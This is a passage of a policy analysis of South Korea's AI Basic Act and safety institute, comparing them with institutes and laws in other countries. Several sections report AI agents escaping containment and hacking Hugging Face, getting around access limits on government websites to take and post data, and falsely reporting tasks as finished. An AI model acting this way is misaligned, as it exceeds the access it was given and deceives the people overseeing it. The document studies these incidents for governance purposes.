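Lee Jae-myung won the presidential election in June 2025, after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. Lee had led the opposition when its members wrote most of the nineteen AI bills, so he inherited a law his own party had helped make and had no need to defend it for the sake of Yoon's summit.

Lee gave two of the main AI posts to people from companies that build large models. Ha Jung-woo of Naver's cloud company, whom ETRI's president had once suggested as head of the safety institute, became Lee's senior secretary for AI. Bae Kyung-hoon moved from LG AI Research to the science ministry, where he became responsible for the decree that would decide whether safety duties applied to LG's models. The conflict of interest is obvious. But both men took office months after the Assembly passed the Act, so their appointments can't explain the vote, though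 they can help explain the decree and its enforcement.

The new government treated the decree as part of its industrial programme. According to ITIF, the agenda for the presidential council's first meeting, on 8 September 2025, covered the draft decree, a national AI computing centre and an AI action plan. The government planned to raise its AI budget from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion in 2026. The finished action plan of February 2026 names twelve areas of work, including AI models, regulatory reform and defence, but none is called safety. The frontier-ambitions explanation predicts this package, except that the safety duties were already law before the money came.

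### The race to build a national model

In June 2025 the government launched a competition to build Korean foundation models, aiming for about 95% of the performance of the world's best systems. Five teams started, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The state lends the teams GPUs and eliminates the weakest in successive rounds.

The first round ended in January 2026, a week before the Act took effect. LG came first. NC AI was eliminated, and so was Naver Cloud, even though a former Naver executive worked in the president's office. *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026) explains that the ministry had planned to keep four teams but kept three after a controversy over whether some contestants relied too heavily on foreign technology. The ministry then offered the fourth place to new applicants and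 eliminated teams. Naver, NC AI and Kakao declined, and the start-up Motif Technologies took it.

Motif lost its place in August, although its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international benchmark, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The ministry said Motif had done less well on usability and practical application. Motif objected and asked for detailed scores, according to Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. Three teams remained in the contest afterwards, and the ministry plans to choose the final two in early 2027.

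The ministry does not seem to have made a safety test a condition of support. In the second round, benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert assessments for 35 and user assessments for 25, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). Segye Ilbo's *LG·SKT·업스테이지 독파모 3파전…최종 2팀 2027년 초 선정* reports that 15 of the expert points were for plans to spread AI through industry, and lists no separate score for safety. Safety may have counted in the other 20 expert points, since the experts praised LG for managing its model's risks. Still, the government was paying for the country's largest models, so it could have required an evaluation by its own safety institute without passing a new rule.

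The programme also bears on the choice of a compute threshold. In the second half of 2026 each team was to have about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, at a cost of about 40 billion won per team for six months. A B200 performs roughly 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at a precision often used for training. If a team ran all of them at 40% of full speed for six months (about 1.6 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds) on a single model, the total would be

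1,000 × (2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup>) × 0.4 × (1.6 × 10<sup>7</sup>) ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>

That is a seventh of the Korean threshold, but above the European one of 10<sup>25</sup>. The actual figure could be lower or higher, because teams spend part of their computing on experiments and some have their own chips. A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would not have covered the models LG had built by 2025, but it might have covered the ones the state was about to pay for. The state-funded models therefore support the frontier-ambitions explanation of the threshold better than LG's older models do. However, there is no sign that officials made this calculation, and they released the draft decree before anyone knew how many chips the teams would have in 2026.

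The government has since decided that the competition is too small. In October 2026 the ministry said it would continue the competition and add a separate programme for frontier models. The 2027 budget proposal sets aside 4.7 trillion won for the new programme. Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung explained that the gap with the best models had widened since the American company Anthropic announced Mythos in April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*.

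Newspim's *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자* (2026) reports that Bae told lawmakers he had first thought of giving the frontier work to the competition's two winners. He dropped the idea because increasing their support from about 1,000 GPUs to more than 10,000 would have looked like favouritism. On the same assumptions as before, 10,000 B200s would pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a little over four months. The first Korean model subject to the Act's frontier duty may well be one that the science ministry has helped to fund.

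### A law on time, with enforcement deferred

The government kept the Act's start date of 22 January 2026 but put off most investigations and fines for at least a year. Postponing the Act would have required a vote in the Assembly, but the ministry could decide by itself how strictly to enforce it. Delaying enforcement also meant the government could assure start-ups and Washington that the law would not hurt anyone soon, while still claiming to lead the world in regulating AI.

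The duties apply during the grace period, so Startup Alliance warned in December that deferring investigations would not remove the legal risk. A product designed in 2026 will probably still be on sale when the fines begin, and a bank or hospital may ask its suppliers to comply before then. President Lee told his aides on the first day to listen to industry's concerns. A ministry spokesperson said the grace period could be extended if industry conditions at home or abroad required it, according to Ynetnews.

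On 30 December 2025, three weeks before the Act took effect, the Assembly passed an amendment that merged nine separate bills. Lawmakers could have done more for the Act's critics by using the amendment to postpone or weaken the safety duties. Instead, it left the duties unchanged and mainly gave a legal basis to projects that the government had already announced, such as the renamed presidential council and a national AI research institute, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025). It also encouraged public bodies to use AI. Leaving the duties unchanged is fairly good evidence that support for the Act had outlasted both Yoon's presidency and the summit, though lawmakers may have seen little reason to fight over duties that the ministry did not plan to enforce yet.

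The amendment's provision on access to AI sounds the most like a concession to rights groups. It requires the government, when making policy, to hear people who have difficulty using AI products. Most of the amendment took effect with the Act, and the rest followed on 21 July 2026. For the July provisions, the ministry proposed to count job seekers, farmers, fishers and women returning to work among these vulnerable groups, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). This would give job seekers a say in how to make AI easier to use, but no new protection against employers' hiring software.

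## 2026: the law and the institute in operation

South Korea hosted no AI summit in 2026, and Yoon, who had promised the institute, was out of office. The AI Basic Act was in force, and frontier models had begun to cause incidents that were mostly hypothetical in 2024. These changes make 2026 a new test of why Korea built its safety institutions. If only the summit had sustained them, they should have weakened without it. If officials feared dangerous AI, the institutions should have grown as the danger became visible. If the government mainly wanted Korean frontier models, most of the new money should have gone to building them.

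The test isn't perfect, because a government may keep an institution for different reasons than its predecessor had for founding it.

### About ten requests in eight months

When the Act took effect, the science ministry opened an online service where companies could ask whether their AI counted as high-impact. By mid-September the service had received only about ten requests, according to the Seoul Shinmun (2026).

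That could mean few Korean services are high-impact, as the ministry believes, but companies have other reasons not to ask. In *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), a newspaper column, the lawyer Lee Geun-woo notes that the ministry tells companies to ask only if they are still in doubt after their own assessment, and that they have to submit a product description and an outline of the training data. While the ministry is holding back fines, a company that suspects its service is high-impact has little to gain from asking.

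Lee Geun-woo also reads the category more broadly than officials did in January, and thinks it could cover promotions too. He warns that if a manager simply approves the software's ranking, the records may even show that the review was a formality.

Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, raised a different problem at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November, which ZDNet Korea covered. Kang pointed out that the Act's duties fall on companies that "provide" AI. A bank that builds its own software to screen loan applications could argue that it provides loans and only uses the AI internally, so it is neither a developer nor a deployer. It might then conclude that it doesn't have to tell applicants about the software, and applicants who don't know AI assessed them can't easily challenge the result. Kang did not say this reading was correct, and asked for clearer rules to exclude it. Rights groups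 had raised much the same worry about the bills in 2024.

The Act may influence companies it does not clearly cover. Kang reported that some were considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm customers but were not high-impact.

The ministry is revising its guidelines on which systems are high-impact and what their operators must do. It is collecting examples of harm to inform the revision, which it aims to finish in January 2027, or in the first half of that year at the latest. The minimum grace period also ends in January, so companies may not get clearer rules until fines are already possible.

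South Korea is nevertheless formally ahead of the EU, which has postponed its rules for AI in hiring and credit scoring until December 2027, as the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook notes in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026).

### A frontier duty that applied to nobody

The duty in Article 32 was a precaution against highly advanced AI getting out of control, according to the Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 'AI 기본법' 전면 시행*. In January officials said that no model in the world met the article's conditions, and the ministry does not appear to have named one since, even though the kind of event Article 32 was meant for occurred in 2026.

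OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Standard's *OpenAI and Poland NASK collaborate on AI safety research* mentions the attack among several reports of rogue behaviour by agents. In a column for the Seoul Shinmun, Min Na-ri (2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents got around access limits on government websites and posted 53 images from ChatGPT users elsewhere. OpenAI told the Australian government roughly three months later.

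The 24-hour reporting rule applies only to developers whose models fall under Article 32, and it is unclear whether it would cover an incident in Australia. Min writes that South Korea still has to decide what counts as an incident and when companies must report it. The guidelines already specify both, but only for Article 32 models, and the ministry thought there were none.

The ministry's behaviour makes that view hard to defend. On 18 May it held a workshop on AI and cybersecurity with OpenAI, the National Intelligence Service, the foreign ministry, the financial regulator and the safety institute. Money Today's *韓 정부, 오픈AI 보안협의체 'TAC' 참여할까* (2026) reports that the ministry had asked OpenAI for cooperation and information about threats. OpenAI demonstrated what its latest model could do in cybersecurity. The government invited its intelligence service to discuss the model's hacking abilities,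 so it evidently thought the model could have the serious effects that Article 32 requires, even if the ministry did not know the model's training compute.

### July's decree and August's principles

The amended Act and decree took full effect on 21 July. Apart from the wider definition of vulnerable groups, the changes mostly promote industry. Public bodies must consider AI products first when they buy goods and services. Ministries can ask the government's venture capital fund to invest in AI start-ups, and universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with state support. Shin & Kim, who summarised the draft in May, mention no new safety duty.

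Under the procurement rule, the Korea AI and Software Industry Association now confirms which products really use AI and so qualify for priority, although the science ministry can add others. The association is therefore checking the products of the industry it represents, which strengthens the objections that civil society groups raised in 2024.

On 24 August the government also published new national principles for AI ethics, with three core values and seven guidelines. Like the standards of December 2020, they have no legal force. Kyoungjin Choi, the law professor who had wanted the Act to contain only general principles, described them as a declaration of what the government considers important. In *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026), an industry official said that companies had to do these things anyway. Korean policy evidently still uses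 voluntary guidance alongside binding rules. The government has promised checklists for particular industries, which could make the principles more useful.

### Forty-two models and few results

The safety institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. In May 2026 it published a list of the models and the kinds of test, but no scores. The main exception was Kanana, a Kakao model that the institute had evaluated with a Korean standards body. ZDNet Korea reported that some people had begun to question what the institute was achieving.

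Forty-two models in sixteen months is roughly one every twelve days. For an institute that planned to have about 30 staff, that pace suggests it ran standard tests more than long investigations of single models. Standard tests are useful for comparing models but less likely to find a dangerous ability nobody expected.

People in the industry said the institute kept detailed results secret because they would have shown how far Korean models, including those in the state's own competition, were behind the leading foreign ones. This is speculation, but if it is right, being part of ETRI made the institute reluctant to publish.

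The institute began to publish more in June. Its first detailed report described a test it ran with Singapore's institute to see whether AI agents leak sensitive data while following ordinary instructions, with no attacker involved. The testers found that an agent could do its task well and still handle data unsafely. Some agents also reported finishing a job without having run the tool it required. The report labels the models A, B and C, so a company choosing an agent could not use it to avoid the worst one.

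Director Kim Myung-joo promised to publish nearly everything in future unless the company concerned refuses, and said some models might remain anonymous. The institute allows these exceptions because it has no legal powers, and a company that dislikes publicity could stop cooperating. But a company whose model does badly has the most reason to refuse, so the published results may make AI look safer than it is.

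The institute seems to have taken on more subjects during the year. In *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (2026), Jung Hyun-jung of the Electronic Times describes tests of new models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous action by agents. On 8 and 9 October, 30 people attended the institute's first technical workshop with its Japanese counterpart. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reports in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* that the Korean side presented its work on evaluating models and on multimodal red-teaming, which tests systems that handle images or sound as well as text.

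Hosting the Seoul summit may explain why South Korea founded the institute in 2024, but within two years the institute had taken on other work and gained other supporters.

### Agreements with three leading developers

In April 2026 the science ministry signed a memorandum with Google DeepMind that included work on safety frameworks and testing methods. On 17 June the institute signed one with OpenAI, and the next day the ministry signed one with Anthropic.

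OpenAI and the institute agreed to share knowledge of benchmarks and methods for evaluating AI in high-risk fields. They plan to use the institute's Korean-language test data to check for false answers and safety problems from a Korean perspective, and to work on international standards. The Anthropic agreement deals more directly with severe risks. It covers misuse in a Korean context, attempts to make autonomous agents misbehave, and the quick exchange of information about cyber threats and weaknesses in fields such as finance.

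| Work | Date | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Agent test with Singapore | First half of 2026 | Data leaks and false reports of finished work |
| OpenAI agreement | 17 June | High-risk fields, Korean-language performance, standards |
| Anthropic agreement (ministry) | 18 June | Autonomous agents, misuse, cybersecurity |
| Tests described by the Electronic Times | October | Cybersecurity, national security, autonomous agents |
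| Workshop with Japan | 8–9 October | Model evaluation and multimodal red-teaming |

Severe risks take up a good part of this list, more than one would expect from an institute founded only to help exporters. But most of the evidence for that work consists of plans and descriptions. The one detailed result published by June concerned agent reliability and ordinary privacy. It has some bearing on severe risks, because an agent that misreports its work is hard to supervise on any task.

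The Korean-language work can also help foreign companies. A model's safeguards may work in English but fail in Korean, and foreign institutes are unlikely to check for this. Korean-language testing is probably the most useful thing the Korean institute can offer OpenAI, which has far more staff and computing power of its own.

None of the reported terms gives the institute a right to test models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had granted the American institute that right in 2024. OpenAI made a similar agreement with a Polish research institute in October 2026. Its agreement with Seoul is therefore weak evidence that the company regards South Korea as an especially important partner.

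When the institute opened, the ministry named the technical limits of AI, its misuse and loss of control as the risks it would study. Two years later, Kim was more concerned with ordinary people. He told ZDNet Korea on 19 November that even people who don't use AI could become its victims, and that a country becoming an AI society needed somewhere to discuss the public's new worries.

### Nine bills in six weeks

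Between 22 June and 3 August, lawmakers filed nine bills to amend the Act. Several of the sponsors had also written bills in 2024, and some now had different concerns (An Se-jun, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*).

Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party, now in opposition, proposed letting the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. He argued that the Act had only general rules on high-impact AI and no proper system for dealing with dangerous models or the cyber threats they posed. He either overlooked Article 32 or considered it useless. The latter would be understandable while the article's duty applied to no known model.

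His approach would let the government, rather than the developer, decide which models are covered. The government could designate a small model because of its dangers, without knowing its training compute. This would also address an objection some Korean companies raised when the Act took effect, that a model trained with a lot of compute is not necessarily dangerous. But the government would need evidence to justify a designation, and the institute still has no legal right to collect it.

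Two bills from the governing Democratic Party also concern security. Kim Hyun's bill would require companies to define an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Chae Hyun-il's would require public bodies to review security before using AI, control its access to their systems and prevent leaks of public data.

Other bills would lighten the Act's burdens. Kim Woo-young, who in 2024 had proposed a reporting duty for high-risk foundation models, now wanted to exempt minor AI edits such as colour correction from labelling. Lee Hoon-ki, the sponsor of the impact assessment, proposed a general principle that companies may train AI on non-personal data. A bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the small Progressive Party would instead add to the burdens by classifying AI used to assign and manage workers as high-impact.

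Korean officials and lawmakers were already worried about what the new models could do before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Kim Seong-won filed his bill about three weeks later, so he could have been reacting to it. But Kim Hyun filed hers on 25 June, and the government's cybersecurity workshop and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also came before the attack.

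By early August none of the nine bills had got beyond public notice or referral to the science committee. Many more AI bills were pending elsewhere. Ha Jung-woo, by then the full-time vice-chair of the presidential AI council, counted 477 since the current Assembly convened, more than four times the previous Assembly's monthly rate. On 6 November the council adopted a framework that puts the AI Basic Act at the centre and sets principles for ministries to follow in their own laws, according to the Electronic Times' *AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화* (2026).

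Despite the number of bills, the government may be cautious about adding rules. The council's framework puts amending existing laws ahead of passing new ones, and ten days later the government spoke of improving the Act to support innovation. Jung Jun-hwa of the Assembly's research service also asked for a study of costs and benefits before any new regulation. But he thought the Act said too little about compensation and about who is responsible when an agent causes harm. He wanted rules on which actions need a person's approval, because checking an agent's work afterwards may be too late and approving every step would defeat the purpose of using one.

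### The argument over slowing down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. This followed the summer's incidents and the release of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI presented as the beginning of an age of artificial general intelligence.

Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon answered that South Korea was in no position to slow its AI development, and preferred to talk about responsibility for speed. The government hoped that clear rules for risky uses would let the rest of the industry move faster. In *AGI 향해 질주하는 AI* (2026), Jung Hyun-jung calls this kind of approach "safe acceleration". She argues that a country trying to catch up with the United States and China can't wait, but that countries and companies may also come to compete in safety testing.

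Bae's position is reasonable for Korean models. If the danger comes from the most capable systems, a Korean slowdown would do little to reduce it, because none of those systems are Korean. His position is weaker for foreign models that Koreans use. The guidelines his ministry was revising at the time cover high-impact uses such as hiring and health care, and clearer rules on those uses would not have stopped agents from escaping an American company's test environment.

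Min's column makes a more demanding proposal. She writes that there had been plenty of warnings but no way to check companies' promises. South Korea has a law and an institute, but it has not yet decided how much of a model outsiders may examine or what happens to a company that breaks a safety promise. She adds that even companies that have invited outside evaluators still choose who they are and decide what to publish.

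### An export control and the case for Korean models

At his first press conference as vice-chair, on 31 August, Ha warned that American export controls like the one in June on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 could return at any time. He said unequal access to leading models could turn into unequal national capabilities. "Korea needs to maintain its own capabilities to make frontier AI models," he said, according to Nam Hyun-woo (2026) in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*. Nam writes that the June episode had spread fears that advanced AI had become a strategic asset.

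Ha, who came from Naver, had wanted Korean models long before June, so the export control may have given him a better argument for a view he already held. It is a good argument, because a Korean hospital or bank that relies on a foreign model could lose access to it through a decision in Washington that has nothing to do with South Korea. The safety institute could lose access in the same way, and then it couldn't test the model.

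A national model would solve only part of the problem. The teams in the government's competition train on chips from Nvidia, an American company, and Washington could restrict those too. Ha himself doubted that the competition was working as intended and questioned whether it could still narrow the gap with frontier models. The larger programme that the ministry announced in October partly addressed these concerns.

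The government therefore worried that someone would use the new frontier models against South Korea, and that South Korea would be unable to use them. The first worry led to workshops, agreements, wider testing and several bills. Most of the money went to the second. The 4.7 trillion won proposed for frontier models in 2027 is roughly 300 times a typical safety institute's annual budget in 2024.

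That ratio overstates the difference in priority, because testing a model costs far less than training one. Legal powers are a fairer measure. Giving the institute a right to examine the models it is supposed to evaluate would cost the state very little, yet the government does not appear to have proposed this in 2026, even after the attack on Hugging Face. It took the threat seriously enough to ask American companies for help, but it required nothing new of them. The ambition to build frontier models and dependence on foreign suppliers explain its spending that year much better than fear of an accident does.

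## 2023 to 2026: when other countries founded institutes and passed laws

Other countries provide the best available evidence of what South Korea would have done if it hadn't hosted the second summit, since Korean events alone can't show this. They faced the same new models and attended many of the same meetings, but most of them never hosted a summit.

| Country | Institute announced | Institute opened | Summit hosted | Companies among the first 16 Seoul signatories | Binding frontier duty |
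|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | 2 November 2023 | November 2023 | 0 | None |
| United States | November 2023 | February 2024 | None | 9 | State laws only |
| Japan | 21 December 2023 | 14 February 2024 | None (chaired the G7 in 2023) | 0 | None |
| Singapore | 22 May 2024 | 22 May 2024 | None | 0 | None |
| Canada | April 2024 | November 2024 | None | 1 | None |
| France | Early 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 | 1 | EU AI Act |
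| India | January 2025 (reportedly) | Unclear | February 2026 | 0 | None |
| Australia | November 2025 | First half of 2026 | None | 0 | Planned |
| South Korea | 21 May 2024 | 27 November 2024 | May 2024 | 2 | Article 32 |

The signatories column roughly indicates whether a country's companies train large models. It counts how many of the first 16 companies to accept the Frontier AI Safety Commitments came from each country, using the country-by-country list in *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024). The count misses smaller developers, and it is zero for Britain because Google DeepMind, though based in London, belongs to an American company.

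Signatories are only a rough guide to which countries have national champions, but they are enough to test the domestic-champions explanation. Britain, Japan, Singapore and Australia founded institutes without a signatory of their own, so a government doesn't need a national champion to want an institute. Having a champion doesn't reliably lead to frontier duties either. Canada has a signatory but no duty, and France's duty comes from a European law that also covers countries with no large developer.

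### Institutes without a summit

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced Japan's institute to a government advisory council seven weeks after Bletchley, going by the date in *AI Strategy Council* (2023), from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. He said that international awareness of AI safety was growing and that Japan needed a body to study evaluation methods and create standards, according to Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024*. The institute opened a few weeks late, on 14 February 2024, according to the economy ministry's release *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024). That was about 15 weeks after Bletchley, whereas South Korea took almost 13 months to open its own.

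Singapore had an easier task because it gave the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024) dates the designation to 22 May, the second day of the Seoul summit. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) records that the centre had opened in June 2022, so the designation may not have changed its work much.

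Canada's timing was the closest to South Korea's. Its government promised C$50 million for an institute in April 2024, according to Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*. The institute opened that November, according to an overview by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025). The overview puts Singapore's designation a year too late, so its other dates may also be wrong, but an opening in late 2024 is consistent with the April promise. Canada therefore announced its institute about six weeks before South Korea did, and the two institutes opened in the same month, although Canada did not host a summit.

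These dates fit poorly with the hosting explanation. Four non-hosts in the table opened institutes in or before November 2024, the month South Korea opened its own.

A crude calculation suggests that South Korea would have had a roughly 80% chance of founding an institute by the end of 2024 if it had not hosted the summit. Ten countries signed the Seoul statement on cooperation between institutes. Five remain after excluding France, Germany and Italy, which could rely partly on the EU's AI Office, and Britain and South Korea, which hosted summits. Four of those five had an institute by the end of 2024. With so few cases, one different decision would have changed the figure to 60% or 100%.

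Australia is the exception among the five. It signed the Seoul statement and joined the network in 2024, but opened its institute only in 2026. If South Korea had not hosted a summit, it might have acted like Canada, which would mean that hosting changed very little, or like Australia, which would mean that hosting brought the institute forward by more than a year. The first looks more likely from the table, but the second is still possible.

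Japan is a less clear case than Canada or Singapore. As chair of the G7 in 2023, it led the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of talks on rules for advanced AI. Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024) lists both those talks and the British summit as the institute's background. The G7 countries agreed principles and a code of conduct in October and a wider framework in December, the month of Kishida's announcement. Japan had therefore been a host in a sense, and may have felt a similar need to follow up its own diplomacy. But if any leading role in AI diplomacy counts as hosting, almost every government in the table could qualify as a host, and the explanation becomes very hard to refute.

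### The "Bletchley effect"

The British minister Michelle Donelan attributed the spread of institutes to what she called the "Bletchley effect". *UK and South Korea Prepare for Next Global AI Safety Summit* (Carter, 2024) quotes her using the phrase a month before the Seoul summit. In Seoul, she said in a statement published by the UK government that after she had announced the world's first institute, "other nations followed this call to arms by establishing their own". The next day, in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, she described Bletchley as a summit "which I spearheaded".

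Donelan may be right, though she was claiming credit for herself and her government. If she is, her claim supports imitation more than hosting as the explanation, because it is about how Britain's summit affected its guests. South Korea was one of them, and its science minister first spoke of an institute within a week of the summit.

The British statement named the United States, Japan and Singapore as countries that had followed Britain. That description fits Japan best, since METI named the British and American institutes as partners on the day Japan's institute opened. It fits the United States less well. Britain launched its institute at the end of the Bletchley summit, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* already lists the United States as a partner. The Americans announced their institute at about the same time, so the two governments were probably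 coordinating. Singapore's centre was older than the British institute, although its government may have borrowed the name from Britain.

The British statement of 21 May counted Singapore's institute among those already launched, a day before Singapore designated it. Britain evidently knew about the designation in advance. Singapore seems to have timed it for the summit, which suggests that guest countries, as well as the host, may treat a summit as a deadline.

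Donelan also said in Seoul that the cooperation the summits had started would help countries form domestic legislation, according to LBC's *AI safety summits could help shape UK legislation, Technology Secretary says* (2024). Nine months later, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) described Britain's own approach as non-statutory so far, with a draft law possibly a few months away. Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, still has no binding legal duties for frontier AI developers.

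### The first-wave study

Araujo, Fort and Guest made the most detailed early comparison of the institutes. Working mostly from official documents, they compare the mandates, plans and published work of the British, American and Japanese institutes, which they call the "first wave". They look more briefly at similar bodies in the EU, Singapore, Canada and France. South Korea is not among the seven because its institute had not opened when they finished in October 2024.

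They found that the three first-wave institutes were all government bodies with technical staff, a focus on the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. Each worked on research, standards and cooperation, with model testing at the centre. In practice, though, only Britain had published substantial test results, and Japan had said it would not do research and development itself.

The Korean institute has most of these features and, like the American and Japanese ones, belongs to an existing technical agency. Imitation would produce this kind of similarity. But Korean officials also gave the institute the job of helping companies make products safe. That is closer to the "second wave" of institutes that Araujo and colleagues thought might come, which would pursue innovation as well as safety.

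The study is much weaker evidence about causes. Araujo and colleagues say the Bletchley process "heavily influenced" all three institutes, but they write that explaining why institutes emerged is beyond their scope. They didn't interview officials about the decision or compare countries that founded institutes with countries that chose not to. Because every country in their sample has an institute, they can't rule out that Bletchley impressed governments without one just as much, in which case it wouldn't explain why some countries founded institutes and others didn't.

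### The hosts after Seoul

Japan's overview dates the French institute, INESIA, to February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. The French government had more than a year's notice of the summit and seems to have used it as a deadline, which supports the idea that hosting a summit leads governments to act sooner.

However, France had begun this work before the summit. Araujo and colleagues counted a French "AI Evaluation Center" among the world's institutes in 2024, and Jackson mentioned a French facility that May. The summit may have led France to create a new national institute, or mainly to give existing work a new name and a wider mandate.

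The dates make India a weak second example of a host that founded an institute for its own summit. India reportedly announced an institute at the end of January 2025, more than a year before its summit in New Delhi and before it had publicly taken on that summit, so hosting is a poor explanation for the announcement. Co-chairing the Paris summit, which took place less than two weeks after the announcement, could have had a similar effect. Indians had also been debating the idea since at least September 2024, when, according to Araujo and colleagues, local discussion centred on AI in health, education and agriculture.

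If India's reported date is right, six of the nine countries in the table announced an institute during one of these summits or within about two weeks of it. Britain and the United States did so around Bletchley, South Korea and Singapore around Seoul, and France and India around Paris. Only three of the six were the main hosts. The summits clearly affected when governments announced institutes, but they could influence guests as well as hosts, so South Korea might have announced its institute on the same day in May 2024 even if Singapore had hosted the summit.

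### Institutes without frontier duties

Britain, Japan, Singapore and Canada have all had institutes since 2024, but none has a binding duty for frontier AI. Araujo and colleagues report a worry that voluntary cooperation through institutes could reduce willingness to regulate. That did not happen in South Korea, but its institute does not explain its frontier rules well.

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in 2025. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law works through guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and has no penalties for private companies. Unlike Korea's law, it has no compute threshold.

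Japanese politicians had many of the same motives as Korean ones. On 27 May 2025, the upper house's Cabinet Committee adopted a resolution on how the government should apply the law. The committee noted that foreign companies supplied most of the generative AI services used in Japan and that these services had problems with the Japanese language, and it called for a national effort to develop domestic ones. It asked the government to treat AI as strategically important for competitiveness and to support the development and export of models. It also called for research on alignment and action against deepfake pornography, especially of children.

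None of this led Japan to impose a duty on frontier AI. The committee told the government to avoid burdening companies heavily when investigating them. It asked for regulation to be considered only if new risks emerged that existing laws and guidelines couldn't handle. Japan had an institute, an ambition to build national models and public concern about deepfakes, and still chose voluntary measures. This is fairly strong evidence that frontier ambitions and worries about deepfakes, even together, are not enough to explain Article 32.

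Hosting the Seoul summit may not explain why South Korea's law differs from Japan's, because the two countries also drafted their laws differently and passed them at different times. The Japanese government drafted its own bill, while members of the Korean Assembly had been filing bills with high-risk categories since 2021. South Korea passed its Act in December 2024, a month before President Trump revoked the American executive order. Japan passed its law in May 2025, after the United States and Britain had declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit. Japan's law might have looked more like South Korea's if it had passed in 2024.

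Canada shows that a pending bill was not enough either. Its government proposed an AI and Data Act in 2022, but the bill failed around the time that the country's institute opened. The Korean bill also failed once, in May 2024, but both main parties wanted a new one. Somewhat similarly, EU lawmakers had added duties for the largest models to a bill that began with high-risk uses. In both Korea and the EU, a government or party could add a frontier clause to a law that many people wanted for other reasons. California and New York instead passed separate laws on frontier developers, and New York's, which applies from 2027, will require them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, according to ZDNet Korea.

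### Australia and the OpenAI incident

Australia was the last to consider frontier duties, and did so after a real incident. In its December 2025 National AI Plan, the government rejected a standalone AI law and promised A$29.9 million for an institute, according to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*. The Australian Attorney-General's Department reported that the institute had begun testing frontier systems by July 2026.

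On 10 November 2026 Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced binding rules for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* describes the regulator as a response to an OpenAI agent that had taken information from a government health statistics portal without authorisation on 18 June. OpenAI told the government in September by writing to a general inbox that staff checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

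However, the incident cannot have started the move towards binding rules. On 15 July, before his government knew about the breach, Albanese had already promised in a speech that national AI standards would be "clear, consistent and mandatory" (Gadens, *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation*). Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) called that speech a significant shift in the government's approach.

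The incident more plausibly explains what the November plan contains. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties, including rapid reporting of incidents and independent evaluation of models. Mayger's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reports that a government review of the breach also recommended considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. OpenAI's delay had left the government without information for three months, which likely explains the proposed reporting duty.

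Similarly, some observers credit the Seoul summit with South Korea's law, although lawmakers had mostly designed its high-impact rules before the summit. People tend to credit the outcome of a long process to a dramatic event near its end. In Australia's case, readers can correct this mistake by checking the order of the speeches, which are public and recent.

South Korea adopted its frontier duty without an incident of this kind, but the incident may have made Australia's proposal more practical. Officials expect Australia's institute to carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Korean institute has no clear right to do the same. The Australian plan has no draft bill, start date or threshold yet, and the government could weaken it before it becomes law. Albanese called Australia a "first mover",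 although companies already had such duties in the EU, California and South Korea.

### Nine governments that watched one another

Nine countries are too few to separate this many possible causes. They differ in size, party politics, legal tradition, closeness to the United States and whether they hosted a summit. With so many differences, a long enough search will find one that distinguishes the countries with frontier duties from the rest, though it may not have caused those duties.

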